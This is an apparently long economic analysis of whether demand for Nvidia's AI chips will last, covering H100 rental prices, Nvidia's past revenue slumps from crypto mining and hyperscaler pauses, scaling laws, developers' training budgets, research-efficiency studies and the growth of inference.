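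The exact rental prices are unreliable. In mid-October, one index of completed deals put the H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). The trading platform Ornn recorded a 22% rise in one month, to $3.28 in early September (정, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, 2026). Prices that move so much in a month are a poor guide to what a chip will earn over five years. But the H100 is far from worthless by all of these measures, so a useful life of two or three years was too short an estimate for this chip.

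That does not establish six. The oldest H100s were only about four years old, and chips older than that have done worse. Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, tracks advertised rents at 75 providers in three age groups:

| Chips released | Median hourly rent, October 2024 | Median hourly rent, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 or later | $2.12 | $5.45 |
| 2020 to 2023 | $1.35 | $1.60 |
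| Before 2020 | $1.77 | $1.06 |

The mix of models on offer changed over those two years, which probably explains part of the jump in the newest group. Even so, rent for the oldest chips fell 40% during a severe shortage, when owners could rent out almost any GPU.

Shortage is also the most likely reason the middle group held up. 정 reports that companies unable to get enough of Nvidia's newer chips had turned to the H100. More expensive memory had also raised the price of new servers, and SemiAnalysis found that some operators put off installing them. The financial site ZeroHedge suspects a less healthy cause: lenders would no longer lend as much against chips, so companies that would have bought them had to rent.

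Some of the demand for older chips may last longer than the shortage. SiliconANGLE (2025) expects chips bought for demanding training runs to move to inference as they age, though it thinks Nvidia's faster release schedule will shorten their useful lives from six years to five. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argues that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give older GPUs steady work because the cheapest of them, by its estimate, completes a task for about a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed model. Ornn sells data on GPU prices and gains from interest in that market, but the mechanism is plausible.

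Once new chips are easy to get, H100 owners will have to compete with them on cost. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's GB300 delivers 2.3 times as much computing per dollar as an H100 at its 2025 price. Falling rents would then push the oldest chips out of use. An owner with idle capacity can switch off an old chip without replacing it, although the formula would count each retired chip as a replacement sale for Nvidia. If growth in AI computing stops abruptly, purchases could therefore fall below the replacement level until customers have used up their spare chips.

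## How did Nvidia's earlier booms end?

Nvidia has had three slumps since 2018. In each, sales of the affected products hit bottom only two quarters after their peak. They fell 20% in the mildest slump and 57% in the worst, and took between 15 months and three years to recover. The mildest is the closest precedent for AI, because it came when hyperscalers paused their orders.

### Mining in 2017 and 2018

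Cryptocurrency miners earn coins by verifying transactions. To earn ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, miners used to guess repeatedly at the answer to a puzzle, and the first to guess correctly won the reward. No guess depended on any other, so a GPU could make thousands at once. Ordinary gaming cards, which anyone could buy in a shop, worked well for this.

Ether cost less than $10 at the start of 2017 and nearly $800 a year later, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2022). Mining it became very profitable, and miners began to compete with gamers for Nvidia's graphics cards. Nvidia launched a separate line of cards for large mining operations so that it could sell to miners without leaving gamers short. These cards brought in $289 million in the quarter to April 2018, nearly a tenth of Nvidia's revenue (Rai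 and Nellis, *Nvidia forecast lags Wall Street as crypto demand evaporates*, 2018). Nvidia told analysts on its *NVDA Q1 2019 Earnings Call* that the mining cards had met most of the miners' demand and protected the supply for gamers.

Ether peaked at about $1,400 in January 2018 and was below $100 by December. Nvidia expected to sell about $100 million of mining cards in the quarter to July and sold $18 million, according to its *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2019 Results*. Nvidia then told investors to expect nothing more from mining. The damage looked small then because gaming revenue had just reached a record $1.81 billion.

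The bigger problem was unsold stock. Nvidia sells most of its gaming chips to companies that build the cards and supply the shops. It records the revenue when it ships to these companies, so cards could pile up on shelves while its own sales looked healthy. Patrick Moorhead, an analyst quoted by GamesBeat, thought that gaming customers had probably ordered two to three times what they needed during the mining boom, to be sure of getting enough. Over-ordering in response to rationing helps cause the bullwhip effect. When miners stopped buying, shops had far too many midrange cards from Nvidia's Pascal generation, and Nvidia was already launching the next generation.

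Huang told analysts in November 2018 that Nvidia had expected falling prices to bring in more buyers, according to Tech Monitor, but too few came. Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $3.18 billion and forecast only $2.70 billion for the quarter to January 2019. The shares fell 18%. In the results announcement, Nvidia (2018) blamed "excess channel inventory post the crypto-currency boom, which will be corrected". On 28 January, the day after the quarter ended, it cut the forecast again, to $2.2 billion, and also blamed the economy, particularly China's (Morris, 2019, *Nvidia Slashes Fourth Quarter Guidance, Citing China’s Economy*).

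Gaming revenue for that quarter was $954 million, 47% below the July peak. Nvidia's total operating income fell 72% from the previous quarter. The company took $128 million in charges for surplus memory chips, boards and other parts, and its inventory had grown from 65 days' worth to 143 in a year, according to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2019 Results*.

Those figures are hard to reconcile with Nvidia's statement that special cards had met most of the miners' demand. Gaming revenue fell by about $850 million between the July and January quarters, almost three times what Nvidia had earned from mining cards in the April quarter. Either miners had bought many more gaming cards than Nvidia suggested, or shops had over-ordered, or both. Nvidia also shipped fewer chips for games consoles, which accounted for part of the fall.

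Gaming revenue didn't pass its old peak until the quarter ending in October 2020, when it reached $2.27 billion. By then Nvidia had released two newer generations of cards, and the pandemic was keeping people at home. Miners did not return in large numbers until 2021.

### What Nvidia did not tell investors

During the mining boom, investors wanted to know how much of Nvidia's growth came from miners, since those sales might disappear if the price of ether fell. Gaming revenue rose 52% year on year in the quarter to July 2017 and 25% in the next. According to the SEC, analysts routinely asked senior managers how much of this growth was due to mining.

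Nvidia couldn't track which gaming cards went to miners, but it had good reason to think that many did. Its salespeople, particularly in China, reported that mining was behind much of the extra demand, and its staff estimated that mining contributed significantly to gaming's growth. In its quarterly reports of August and November 2017, Nvidia acknowledged that mining had affected sales of the special cards but didn't mention its effect on gaming. The SEC found this misleading because it implied that mining had little to do with gaming's growth. Nvidia corrected the omission in its annual report the following February.

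In May 2022 Nvidia agreed to pay a $5.5 million penalty, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. A company can break the rules the SEC applied through negligence, without intending to deceive. The order also covers only two quarters of 2017, well before the slump, and doesn't estimate what share of gaming sales went to miners. It therefore doesn't prove that Nvidia hid the coming fall. Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2019), its report for the quarter to April 2019, records that shareholders did make a similar accusation in a lawsuit filed in December 2018, alleging that Nvidia had misled them about both mining and unsold stock.

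Investors in AI face a similar difficulty because Nvidia doesn't report revenue from training and inference separately. They can't easily tell how much of its revenue depends on the kind of demand most likely to fade.

### The hyperscalers' pause

Nvidia's data centre sales also fell in the winter of 2018–19. In the quarter to July 2018 they were 83% higher than a year earlier, and in the quarter to October they reached a record $792 million, which Huang attributed to AI "advancing at an incredible pace". In the next quarter they fell 14%, to $679 million.

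Kress gave two explanations, according to The Next Platform. Customers around the world had become cautious about the economy, so a number of deals did not close in January. Several hyperscale customers had also paused their purchases at the end of the year. Nvidia called the pause temporary.

Data centre revenue fell again in the quarter to April 2019, to $634 million, 10% less than a year earlier. Nvidia reported that some hyperscalers and other large companies were still buying less, and expected this to continue into the next quarter. Data centre revenue stayed below its year-earlier level for three quarters in a row.

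The acceleration effect is a likely reason for the pause. Hyperscalers had just added a lot of equipment, so they could stop buying for a few months without running short. Their own business was still growing, with Amazon's cloud revenue rising 37% in 2019.

Data centre revenue recovered in the quarter to January 2020, reaching a record $968 million five quarters after its previous peak. Nvidia's agreed purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment, had not yet closed, so the growth came from its existing business.

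The same customers had come back, at least partly for new work. In the November 2019 results reprinted by TechPowerUp, Nvidia expected strong growth from conversational AI and inference. In his letter to shareholders in the annual report (Nvidia, 2020), Huang described inference as the fastest-growing part of the data centre business. Nvidia published no breakdown, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the recovery came from new work and how much from orders that hyperscalers had postponed.

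Cloud companies paused again in late 2022. Nvidia's data centre revenue fell 6% in the quarter to January 2023, largely because of lower sales in China and pauses in cloud providers' building plans, according to the summary in BitcoinMiningStock's *NVIDIA Corporation Q4 FY2023 Earnings Call*. It rose 18% the next quarter, to $4.28 billion. Nvidia forecast total revenue of $11 billion for the quarter after that, far above its previous record (AnandTech's *NVIDIA Reports Q1 FY2024 Earnings*). The rush to build generative AI had begun, and without it the second pause might have lasted as long as the first.

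### The boom and inventory charges of 2020 to 2022

During the pandemic, people stuck at home bought gaming computers, and miners came back as ether climbed to about $4,800 in November 2021. Nvidia's gaming revenue rose from $5.5 billion in fiscal 2020 to $12.5 billion in fiscal 2022, according to Stock Analysis on Net's *Analysis of Revenues*. Nvidia again sold special mining cards, and this time it also limited some gaming cards to about half speed when mining ether. It still could not tell how many gaming cards went to miners.

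Gaming revenue peaked at $3.62 billion in the quarter to 1 May 2022. Ether had lost about 40% of its value by then, and it was close to $1,000 by mid-June. On 8 August, Nvidia (2022) warned that total revenue for the quarter to July would be $6.70 billion, down from its forecast of $8.10 billion. Gaming revenue had fallen by 44% in three months, to $2.04 billion, as the companies that sell Nvidia's cards cut their orders.

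Nvidia also took charges of about $1.32 billion that quarter, mostly for inventory it no longer expected to sell. This was ten times the charge of early 2019. During the shortage, Nvidia had committed to buying parts and manufacturing capacity well in advance, and it had to honour those commitments after customers stopped ordering. Cisco had made the same mistake on a larger scale before its 2001 write-down. Nvidia's supply commitments in 2026 are many times what they were in 2022.

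On 15 September 2022, Ethereum replaced mining with a system in which people who deposit ether as security verify transactions without solving puzzles. The switch came too late to explain the drop in the July quarter by itself. But Ethereum's developers had been planning it for years, so miners had little reason to buy a card that would soon stop earning them money. Many then sold their used cards, which competed with Nvidia's new ones. In the quarter to October 2022, gaming revenue had fallen to about $1.57 billion.

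Gaming revenue took much longer to recover than it had after 2018. In the quarter to January 2024 it was up 56% on a year earlier, partly because shops had returned to normal stock levels (Nvidia's *Q4FY24 CFO Commentary*), but it was still well below its peak. It set a new record of about $3.8 billion in the quarter to April 2025, after Nvidia released another generation of gaming cards. Mining ether with graphics cards never came back, so sales to gamers had to make up the whole loss.

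Thanks to AI, Nvidia's total revenue passed its early 2022 peak by the summer of 2023, almost two years before gaming revenue passed its own peak.

### How the three slumps compare

The table shows gaming revenue for the two mining booms and data centre revenue for the hyperscalers' pause. Recovery time is the time from the old peak to the first quarter that exceeded it.

| Slump | Peak quarter | Lowest quarter | Fall | Quarters to recover | Main cause |
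|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First mining boom | July 2018, $1.81 billion | January 2019, $0.95 billion | 47% | 9 | Ether's price fell and shops had too much stock |
| Hyperscalers' pause | October 2018, $0.79 billion | April 2019, $0.63 billion | 20% | 5 | Hyperscalers and other large customers delayed purchases |
| Pandemic and second mining boom | April 2022, $3.62 billion | October 2022, $1.57 billion | 57% | 12 | Gamers bought less, mining became unprofitable and then ended |

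The slumps look milder in yearly figures, which show whether a market is durable or a temporary boom. Gaming revenue fell only 12% in fiscal 2020, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Releases Q4 FY2020 Earnings*, and more than recovered the next year. Data centre revenue rose in fiscal 2020, from $2.93 billion to $2.98 billion. Only the boom before the last slump comes close to being temporary. Gaming revenue fell 27% in fiscal 2023 and did not pass its old yearly record until fiscal 2026, when it reached $16.0 billion (Stock Analysis' *NVIDIA Corporation (NVDA)*).

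Nvidia did not foresee these slumps far ahead. In November 2018 it made its forecast more than two weeks into the quarter, already knowing that shops had too much stock, and revenue still came in 18% below the forecast. In the quarter to July 2022, revenue was 17% below forecast. AI customers order much further ahead than shops do, which ought to make forecasting easier. Even so, investors should be wary of treating Nvidia's forecast of 75% growth in the year to January 2028 as strong evidence against a slump.

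Nvidia's share price fell more sharply than its sales. It dropped by more than half between early October and late December 2018, and by about two-thirds between November 2021 and October 2022. Both falls began while Nvidia was still reporting record or near-record revenue. Other technology shares also fell in those periods, and investors who held on until the AI boom made back their losses many times over.

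### Would AI buyers behave like miners?

Miners all stopped buying cards at the same time because their income depended on the price of one coin, ether, and they faced much the same calculation everywhere. Suppose a card earns $4 of ether a day when ether costs $800, and uses $1 of electricity. If ether drops to $200, the card only breaks even, and at $100 it loses money.

No single price drives AI companies' demand for chips the way the price of ether drove miners' demand. Hyperscalers can pay for chips with revenue from advertising, online shopping and cloud services, while model developers rely on money from customers and investors. The closest equivalent to ether's price is investors' enthusiasm for AI, which matters most to the newer developers and AI clouds.

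Miners could also resell their cards to gamers, so Nvidia lost the miners' orders and then competed with their used cards. Few gamers could use a rack of 72 GPUs, so surplus AI chips would mostly stay in the AI market, where their owners would rent them out cheaply to companies that might otherwise have bought new ones. This could hurt Nvidia as much as second-hand gaming cards did, although newer chips do more work with the same electricity and space.

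A better reason to expect AI demand to fall more slowly is that hyperscalers plan buildings and power supplies years ahead, while a miner could stop buying cards overnight. But hyperscalers also planned years ahead in 2018, and several still stopped buying within a quarter. A company can finish a data centre and wait before filling it with chips. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis found contracts of four years or longer. These offer some protection because they commit developers to paying for computing, but most are with cloud companies and don't oblige those companies to keep ordering from Nvidia.

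The hyperscalers' pause is therefore a better guide than either mining boom, but Nvidia now depends far more on data centres. They brought in 25% of its revenue in the October 2018 quarter, so a 20% fall in data centre sales reduced total revenue by only 5%. The same percentage fall from the October 2026 quarter would reduce quarterly revenue by $21.5 billion, or 19%. In 2022, growing data centre sales partly offset the fall in gaming sales. Nvidia's other businesses now bring in only about $8 billion a quarter combined, so none of them could offset much of a fall in data centre sales.

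Both hyperscaler pauses ended as new uses for AI chips were taking off, first conversational AI and inference, then generative AI. That supports the view that people keep finding uses for more computing. But there are only two examples, and investors pay attention to Nvidia today partly because those uses arrived when they did. In 2019, new uses and postponed orders had to replace about $160 million of lost sales a quarter. If sales fell by the same percentage today, they would have to replace more than 130 times as much.

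## Could spending on AI training level off?

Spending on AI training cannot keep growing for many years at its 2023 to 2026 pace, because each further improvement takes more computing than the last and spending is already large compared with the world economy. In late 2026, though, developers were still raising their computing budgets fast and getting much better models as a result. Growth will probably slow within a few years, but there is much less evidence that spending will fall.

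Burry expects the training phase to end. According to the saturation argument, this could happen because each increase in computing improves a model by less than the last, so developers need ever larger budgets to make progress that customers will notice. Eventually they run short of training text, money or electricity. Only a handful of companies train the largest models, so a few decisions would be enough to end the growth. Once the next model looked unlikely to repay its cost, those companies would order little beyond replacement hardware.

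### Each improvement costs more than the last

The claim about shrinking returns comes from research on scaling laws, which relate a model's accuracy to the resources that went into it. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models ranging from under a thousand adjustable numbers to 1.5 billion, and measured how badly each one predicted text it had not seen. The error fell along a smooth curve as computing grew:

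error is proportional to 1 / computing^0.05

Each tenfold increase in computing cuts the remaining error by about 11%. If chip prices stayed the same, a developer that had spent $10 million would need to spend $100 million for one such cut, $1 billion for two and $10 billion for three. Halving the error would take about a million times as much computing. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign that this trend was flattening, but noted that it eventually had to.

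Cheaper chips account for only a small part of the growth in training computing. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or tenfold about every 17 months. At the 49% yearly gain in computing per dollar, the price of a given amount of computing takes nearly six years to fall tenfold. Most of the growth came from using more chips and running them for longer.

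Better training methods can also substitute for extra computing. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models and concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that developers had been making models too large and training them on too little text. For ten times the computing, the 2020 rule called for increasing model size about fivefold and the amount of text less than twofold. The new rule increased both about threefold. To test it, the researchers used the same computing as the earlier Gopher model to train Chinchilla, which was a quarter of Gopher's size but was trained on four times as much text. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests.

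*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that even the new rule only gives the lowest error for a fixed training budget. Developers often train a small model for far longer than the rule recommends, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. The more people use a model, the more sense it makes to spend extra on training to save on inference.

A scaling law also doesn't measure how much an improvement is worth. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, point out that performance on a particular task may improve steadily, stall or get worse while the average error falls smoothly. Customers pay for finished tasks, so an 11% cut in error could be worth almost nothing or a great deal. The curve shows that progress gets more expensive, but not when developers will stop paying for it.

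### Text, money and electricity

A model needs about 20 tokens, or fragments of words, for each of its adjustable numbers, according to Hoffmann and colleagues' rule, so the text it needs grows with the square root of the computing used to train it. The largest training run of known size, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5×10^26 arithmetic operations, according to Epoch AI. If a run that size consisted entirely of reading text, it would need about 40 trillion tokens under the rule, and a run 100 times larger would need 400 trillion. People do not write good text nearly fast enough to match that growth. Developers can have models generate more training material, but this also takes computing, so a shortage of text could increase demand for chips if the generated material is good enough to train on.

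Money is a firmer limit. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, the cost of a training run would rise from $1 billion to $150 billion in four years. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that total AI capital expenditure was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of world output. The hyperscalers' capital expenditure already took most of their operating profits.

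Limited electricity mostly affects when developers buy chips. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, and the company's internal forecast for 2027 is in the low double digits. One gigawatt would supply roughly a million American homes, and a data centre of that size takes about two years to build. A developer waiting for power still wants the chips but may order them later.

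Another limit, on the length of training runs, could even help Nvidia. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training computing to longer runs, and expects runs to reach a limit of about nine months around 2027. If a run took longer than that, a rival that started later with newer chips and methods could finish with a better model. Once runs reached the limit, developers that wanted more computing would have to use more chips at once.

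The small number of frontier developers matters most when combined with how much they spend. Epoch AI counts five developers with far more computing power than the rest: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta. Together they probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for 15–20% of it. OpenAI had been quadrupling its computing power each year while the world total tripled. If OpenAI and Anthropic started at 20% and both grew at OpenAI's pace while the world total kept tripling, they would use about 80% of the total within five years.

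After that they could grow only as fast as the industry could supply them. For their computing to keep quadrupling, the world would have to more than double its AI spending every year, even after allowing for better chips. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. This is better evidence for a slowdown than the scaling laws, because it doesn't depend on guessing how much better models can get. But it is evidence only that growth will slow, and a market that stays at its peak still counts as durable.

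### Developers' budgets in 2026

The fivefold yearly growth in training computing is weak evidence about 2026, because Epoch AI has little data on closed models released after early 2025. Developers' spending is easier to track. Anthropic's computing bill was reportedly about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was set to double in the second. It reached nearly $10 billion in the third, according to a November entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. These totals include inference, so spending on training may have grown more slowly.

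The size of the final training run, which produces the released model, is a poor guide to spending on AI training. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, used less computing in its final run than GPT-4.5 did, yet OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. OpenAI had shifted its effort to the later stages of training. Making those stages larger would have taken more time, and the company was under pressure to release a product.

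Most of the money goes to experiments, generated data and models that never come out. Epoch AI pieced together the $5 billion from press reports of documents OpenAI had shown investors, which relied on projections for the last quarter of 2024. It estimated the cost of the final runs itself. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for three to five and a half months. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared the result with two Chinese developers that had published their accounts before listing their shares:

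| Developer | Period | Spending on computing for research and development | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

All three shares are rough estimates. MiniMax's depends heavily on a guess about one video model, and it drops to about 12% without the company's video models. Still, the final run is a small part of the budget at companies of very different sizes. If OpenAI had halved its final runs in 2024 and changed nothing else, its research and development spending would have fallen by only about 5%.

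This is only partly reassuring for Nvidia. Developers always have another idea to test, but spending on experiments is easier to cut than spending on inference, because a developer can abandon a line of research without customers noticing.

### Training by trial and error

Developers also improve models through reinforcement learning, which depends less on human text. A model attempts a task many times, a program checks the results, and training strengthens whatever led to the successes. Producing all those attempts takes a lot of chip time. Denain and Wu assume that reinforcement learning also uses less of each chip's available speed than ordinary training does.

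The method has sped up progress. Epoch AI combines many tests into a capability index, and the best score on it has risen by 14 points a year since the first "reasoning" models appeared in September 2024. Models without this kind of training had gained 6 points a year. But Epoch AI found the acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a program can easily check an answer.

Reinforcement learning may run into the same limits later. It began as a small part of training, so developers could increase it quickly by shifting computing power from other uses. Once it makes up most of the budget, it can grow only as fast as the budget does.

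### What the extra computing buys

If the returns on training were shrinking, new models should be improving more slowly. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. As of early 2025, this "time horizon" had been doubling about every seven months (METR, 2026). By 2026 it was doubling about every 3.6 months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published in November, reported that the abilities useful in AI research were still improving fast but getting harder to measure.

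The exact time horizons are uncertain because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks in its January 2026 set and estimated the times for the rest. The doubling time is more reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for people's failed attempts and uncertain timings. The horizons shifted considerably, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

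A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase in a year. By the 2020 scaling law, a fivefold yearly increase in computing cuts prediction error by only about 8%. Both can be true because a long task has many steps, and one mistake can ruin it. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, it will finish a 69-step task about half the time. At 99.5%, it will finish a 138-step task about as often. Prediction error is not the same as the chance of getting a step wrong, and better methods account for some of the progress, but the example shows how small gains in accuracy can be worth a lot to a customer.

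The gains are weaker where nobody can check the answer automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), AI models designed tests for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If the most valuable work left is of this kind, more training could bring in less money even while the time horizon keeps rising.

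METR, which had unusual access to Anthropic's internal data, concluded that models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It also concluded that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the change. METR saw no strong diminishing returns, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). This is direct evidence against saturation, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

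### Would better research need fewer chips?

AI models have also become better at deciding which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested models and 24 human experts on eight research problems, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. Each participant proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate AI agent wrote the code and ran it on a single H100, with 40 hours of chip time per attempt. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each problem, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.4. At that rate, it could match an expert's 40-hour result in about 17 hours.

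How much computing a developer buys after such a gain depends on how many more results it can use. If it needs only a fixed set of results, it can get them with less than half the chips. If it has a long list of promising ideas, it may buy more computing, because each dollar now produces more than twice as many useful results. If every doubling of useful experiments adds the same amount to a model's value, the gain makes the model more valuable but doesn't change how much the next dollar of computing adds, so the developer has no reason to change its budget. Demand for chips rises if returns diminish more slowly than that and falls if they diminish faster.

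TasteVal gives some support to both outcomes. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results has doubled only about every 15 months. They reach the experts' level much sooner but improve little in the remaining time, which suggests that the same results could be had for less spending. But newer models also make better use of long runs. Claude Fable 5.1 was still improving its result after 30 hours of chip time in 43% of runs, compared with 21% for GPT-5.

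The researchers' cost figures suggest that replacing human experts with AI could also raise demand for chips. An attempt by a human expert cost $9,123 on average, and one by Opus 5.5 cost $282. At most $100 of either sum paid for chip time for the experiments. Most of the expert's cost was salary, while most of Opus's was for running AI models, which also requires chips. A developer that replaced its researchers with AI and kept the same budget could run about 32 times as many attempts and would spend nearly all of the money on computing. If it ran only the same number of attempts, it would keep the savings and Nvidia would gain little.

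These problems were small and well-defined, with a clear score, whereas real research at a frontier developer uses thousands of chips at once. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of the problems, the two models they tested became roughly half as efficient, though with so few problems this could be chance. They also found no truly new idea among the 540 submissions they classified.

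Research at Anthropic roughly doubled in speed without running short of computing for experiments. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks this rules out the view that computing strictly limits research, though he still considers a shortage plausible later on. Such a shortage would benefit Nvidia. If AI can produce research ideas almost without limit, the chips needed to test them will become scarce, and developers will pay more for those chips.

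So far, greater efficiency has not reduced developers' total spending. Anthropic's computing bill more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026, while its models rapidly improved at research. Growing use of its products may explain much of the increase, so the total doesn't show whether efficiency has reduced spending on training.

### Spending because rivals do

Developers may keep spending on training even after the returns become poor, because customers would soon have little reason to pay extra for a company's models if it stopped improving them. Epoch AI notes that models that run on a personal computer catch up with frontier models in less than a year.

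Suppose two developers each earn $30 billion a year and spend $10 billion of it on training. If one stops, it saves $10 billion but loses $15 billion of sales to the other. So neither will stop first, though if both stopped and kept their customers, each would be $10 billion better off. As long as this competition continues, Nvidia's sales depend less on whether better models enlarge the market than on whether developers can afford to keep up with each other.

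Competition therefore makes demand steadier for a time but may make the eventual drop larger. If a struggling developer gives up, the others still have to compete with each other, and they may need more computing to serve the customers it leaves behind. If the leader stops, or only one strong developer is left, the pressure to spend eases. Several developers could then cut their budgets at the same time, after years in which competition had hidden poor returns.

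Nvidia can lose orders if even one developer cuts back, because other companies can use that developer's chips instead of buying new ones. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data centre, with computing power equal to about 300,000 H100s, and part of a second one, for up to $15 billion a year. xAI was still competing and planned a large expansion of the second site, but the deal shows how easily a rival can take over existing chips. Such transfers hardly matter to Nvidia during a shortage, but they would reduce its sales in a weaker market.

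Copying weakens the incentive to be first with a new model. Developers that follow the leaders can read their research, skip many of the failed experiments and train on their models' answers. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models for this purpose. Because followers can skip experiments, Denain and Wu would expect them to spend a larger share of their budgets on final training runs, but only MiniMax clearly does. If followers such as MiniMax or DeepSeek can match a new model cheaply within months, the leader has to train the next one sooner but has less time to earn back the cost of each.

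### If developers slowed down together

An agreement or law that slowed AI development would remove the main penalty for stopping, which is losing customers to rivals that continue. The effect on Nvidia would depend on what the rules restricted. A cap on the size of a single training run might have little effect on its sales, because final runs are a small part of research and development spending and developers could spend the money on experiments instead. A cap on all computing for training and research would matter far more, and a limit on chip production would directly reduce Nvidia's sales.

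If a complete halt to training freed a third of the world's AI chips, moving them to inference would increase the computing available for it by half. A third is a plausible upper range for the five largest developers, if they divided their computing as OpenAI did in 2024, when about three-quarters went to research and development. If the need for inference were doubling every year, the freed chips would cover about seven months of growth, and cloud companies would have little reason to order more during that time. Nvidia's sales could recover afterward if people kept finding new uses for models that were no longer improving.

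## Can running AI models replace training as the source of demand?

Running AI models, known as inference, could become the main source of demand for AI chips. It already took about half of OpenAI's computing by 2025. But chips and software are improving so fast that customers may have to use AI models about 2.5 times as much each year just to keep Nvidia's sales level. Use grew much faster than that in 2025 and 2026, mostly because the models kept getting better. Studies of how customers respond to lower prices suggest that price cuts alone would produce less growth.

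### Why inference is steadier

A developer can postpone a training run, but it loses customers if its model stops answering. Inference also brings in revenue with each batch of answers. If a developer charges $10 for a batch and spends $5 on the computing, the revenue from every extra batch covers the chips it uses. A training run costs the same whether a thousand people or a billion use the finished model.

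Developers can still cut inference if money runs short, by limiting free use, shortening answers or sending easy questions to a smaller model. How often they have to do so depends on what users pay.

But steady use isn't enough for Nvidia. Because of the acceleration effect, a company that handles the same number of requests every year buys only replacement chips. In its highlights from a 2026 conference, Nvidia called inference "persistent, compounding". Persistent use would keep existing chips busy, but use has to keep growing for Nvidia to sell more than replacements.

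### How computing divides between the two

Since Nvidia doesn't publish a split of its sales, the best evidence comes from Epoch AI's estimates of what developers spend:

| Developer and year | Training and research | Inference | Inference share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About $5 billion | $1.8 billion | About 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half of its computing | About half | About 50% |
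| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | About 40% |

The Anthropic figure for inference is the least direct, because Epoch AI took a reported gross margin of 40% on $4.5 billion of revenue and assumed that the other 60% of revenue all went on computing for customers.

Nvidia's sales depend more on how customers divide newly added chips between training and inference than on how they divide their total stock. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had computing power equal to 386,000 H100s in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025. If the shares in the table apply to those totals, inference accounted for about 57% of the computing power OpenAI added in 2025. Computing power for inference would then have grown more than eightfold in a year, while that for training and research would have tripled.

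OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of all AI computing power at the end of 2025, so its split between training and running models is a poor guide to the world's. The five largest developers together probably used less than half, so if each spent half its computing on training and research, that work took up less than a quarter of the world's total. Computing power outside the five developers' combined share is harder to divide because it includes both smaller developers' training and the systems that pick adverts and videos for billions of people.

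The line between training and inference is also blurred. A model's attempts during reinforcement learning count as training, but chips generate them the same way they generate answers for customers. Researchers also use finished models in their work. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. This use counts as inference, but it depends on OpenAI's research budget.

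The same chips can train AI models and run them, and Nvidia's managers present this as a selling point, calling their platform "fungible for every model and workload". This flexibility protects the chips' owners more than it protects Nvidia. If training slows, developers can use their training chips to run models instead, which leaves them with less need to buy new ones.

### Reasoning models and agents

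A language model writes one token at a time, and the chips run the calculation again for each one. Early chatbots started their answer straight away, but reasoning models write out their working first. If a model writes 6,000 tokens of working before a 300-token answer, it produces 21 times as many tokens as the answer alone. The extra working lets developers improve answers by using more computing at the time of the request. In Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), managers listed this as a third reason for demand to grow, alongside the early and late stages of training.

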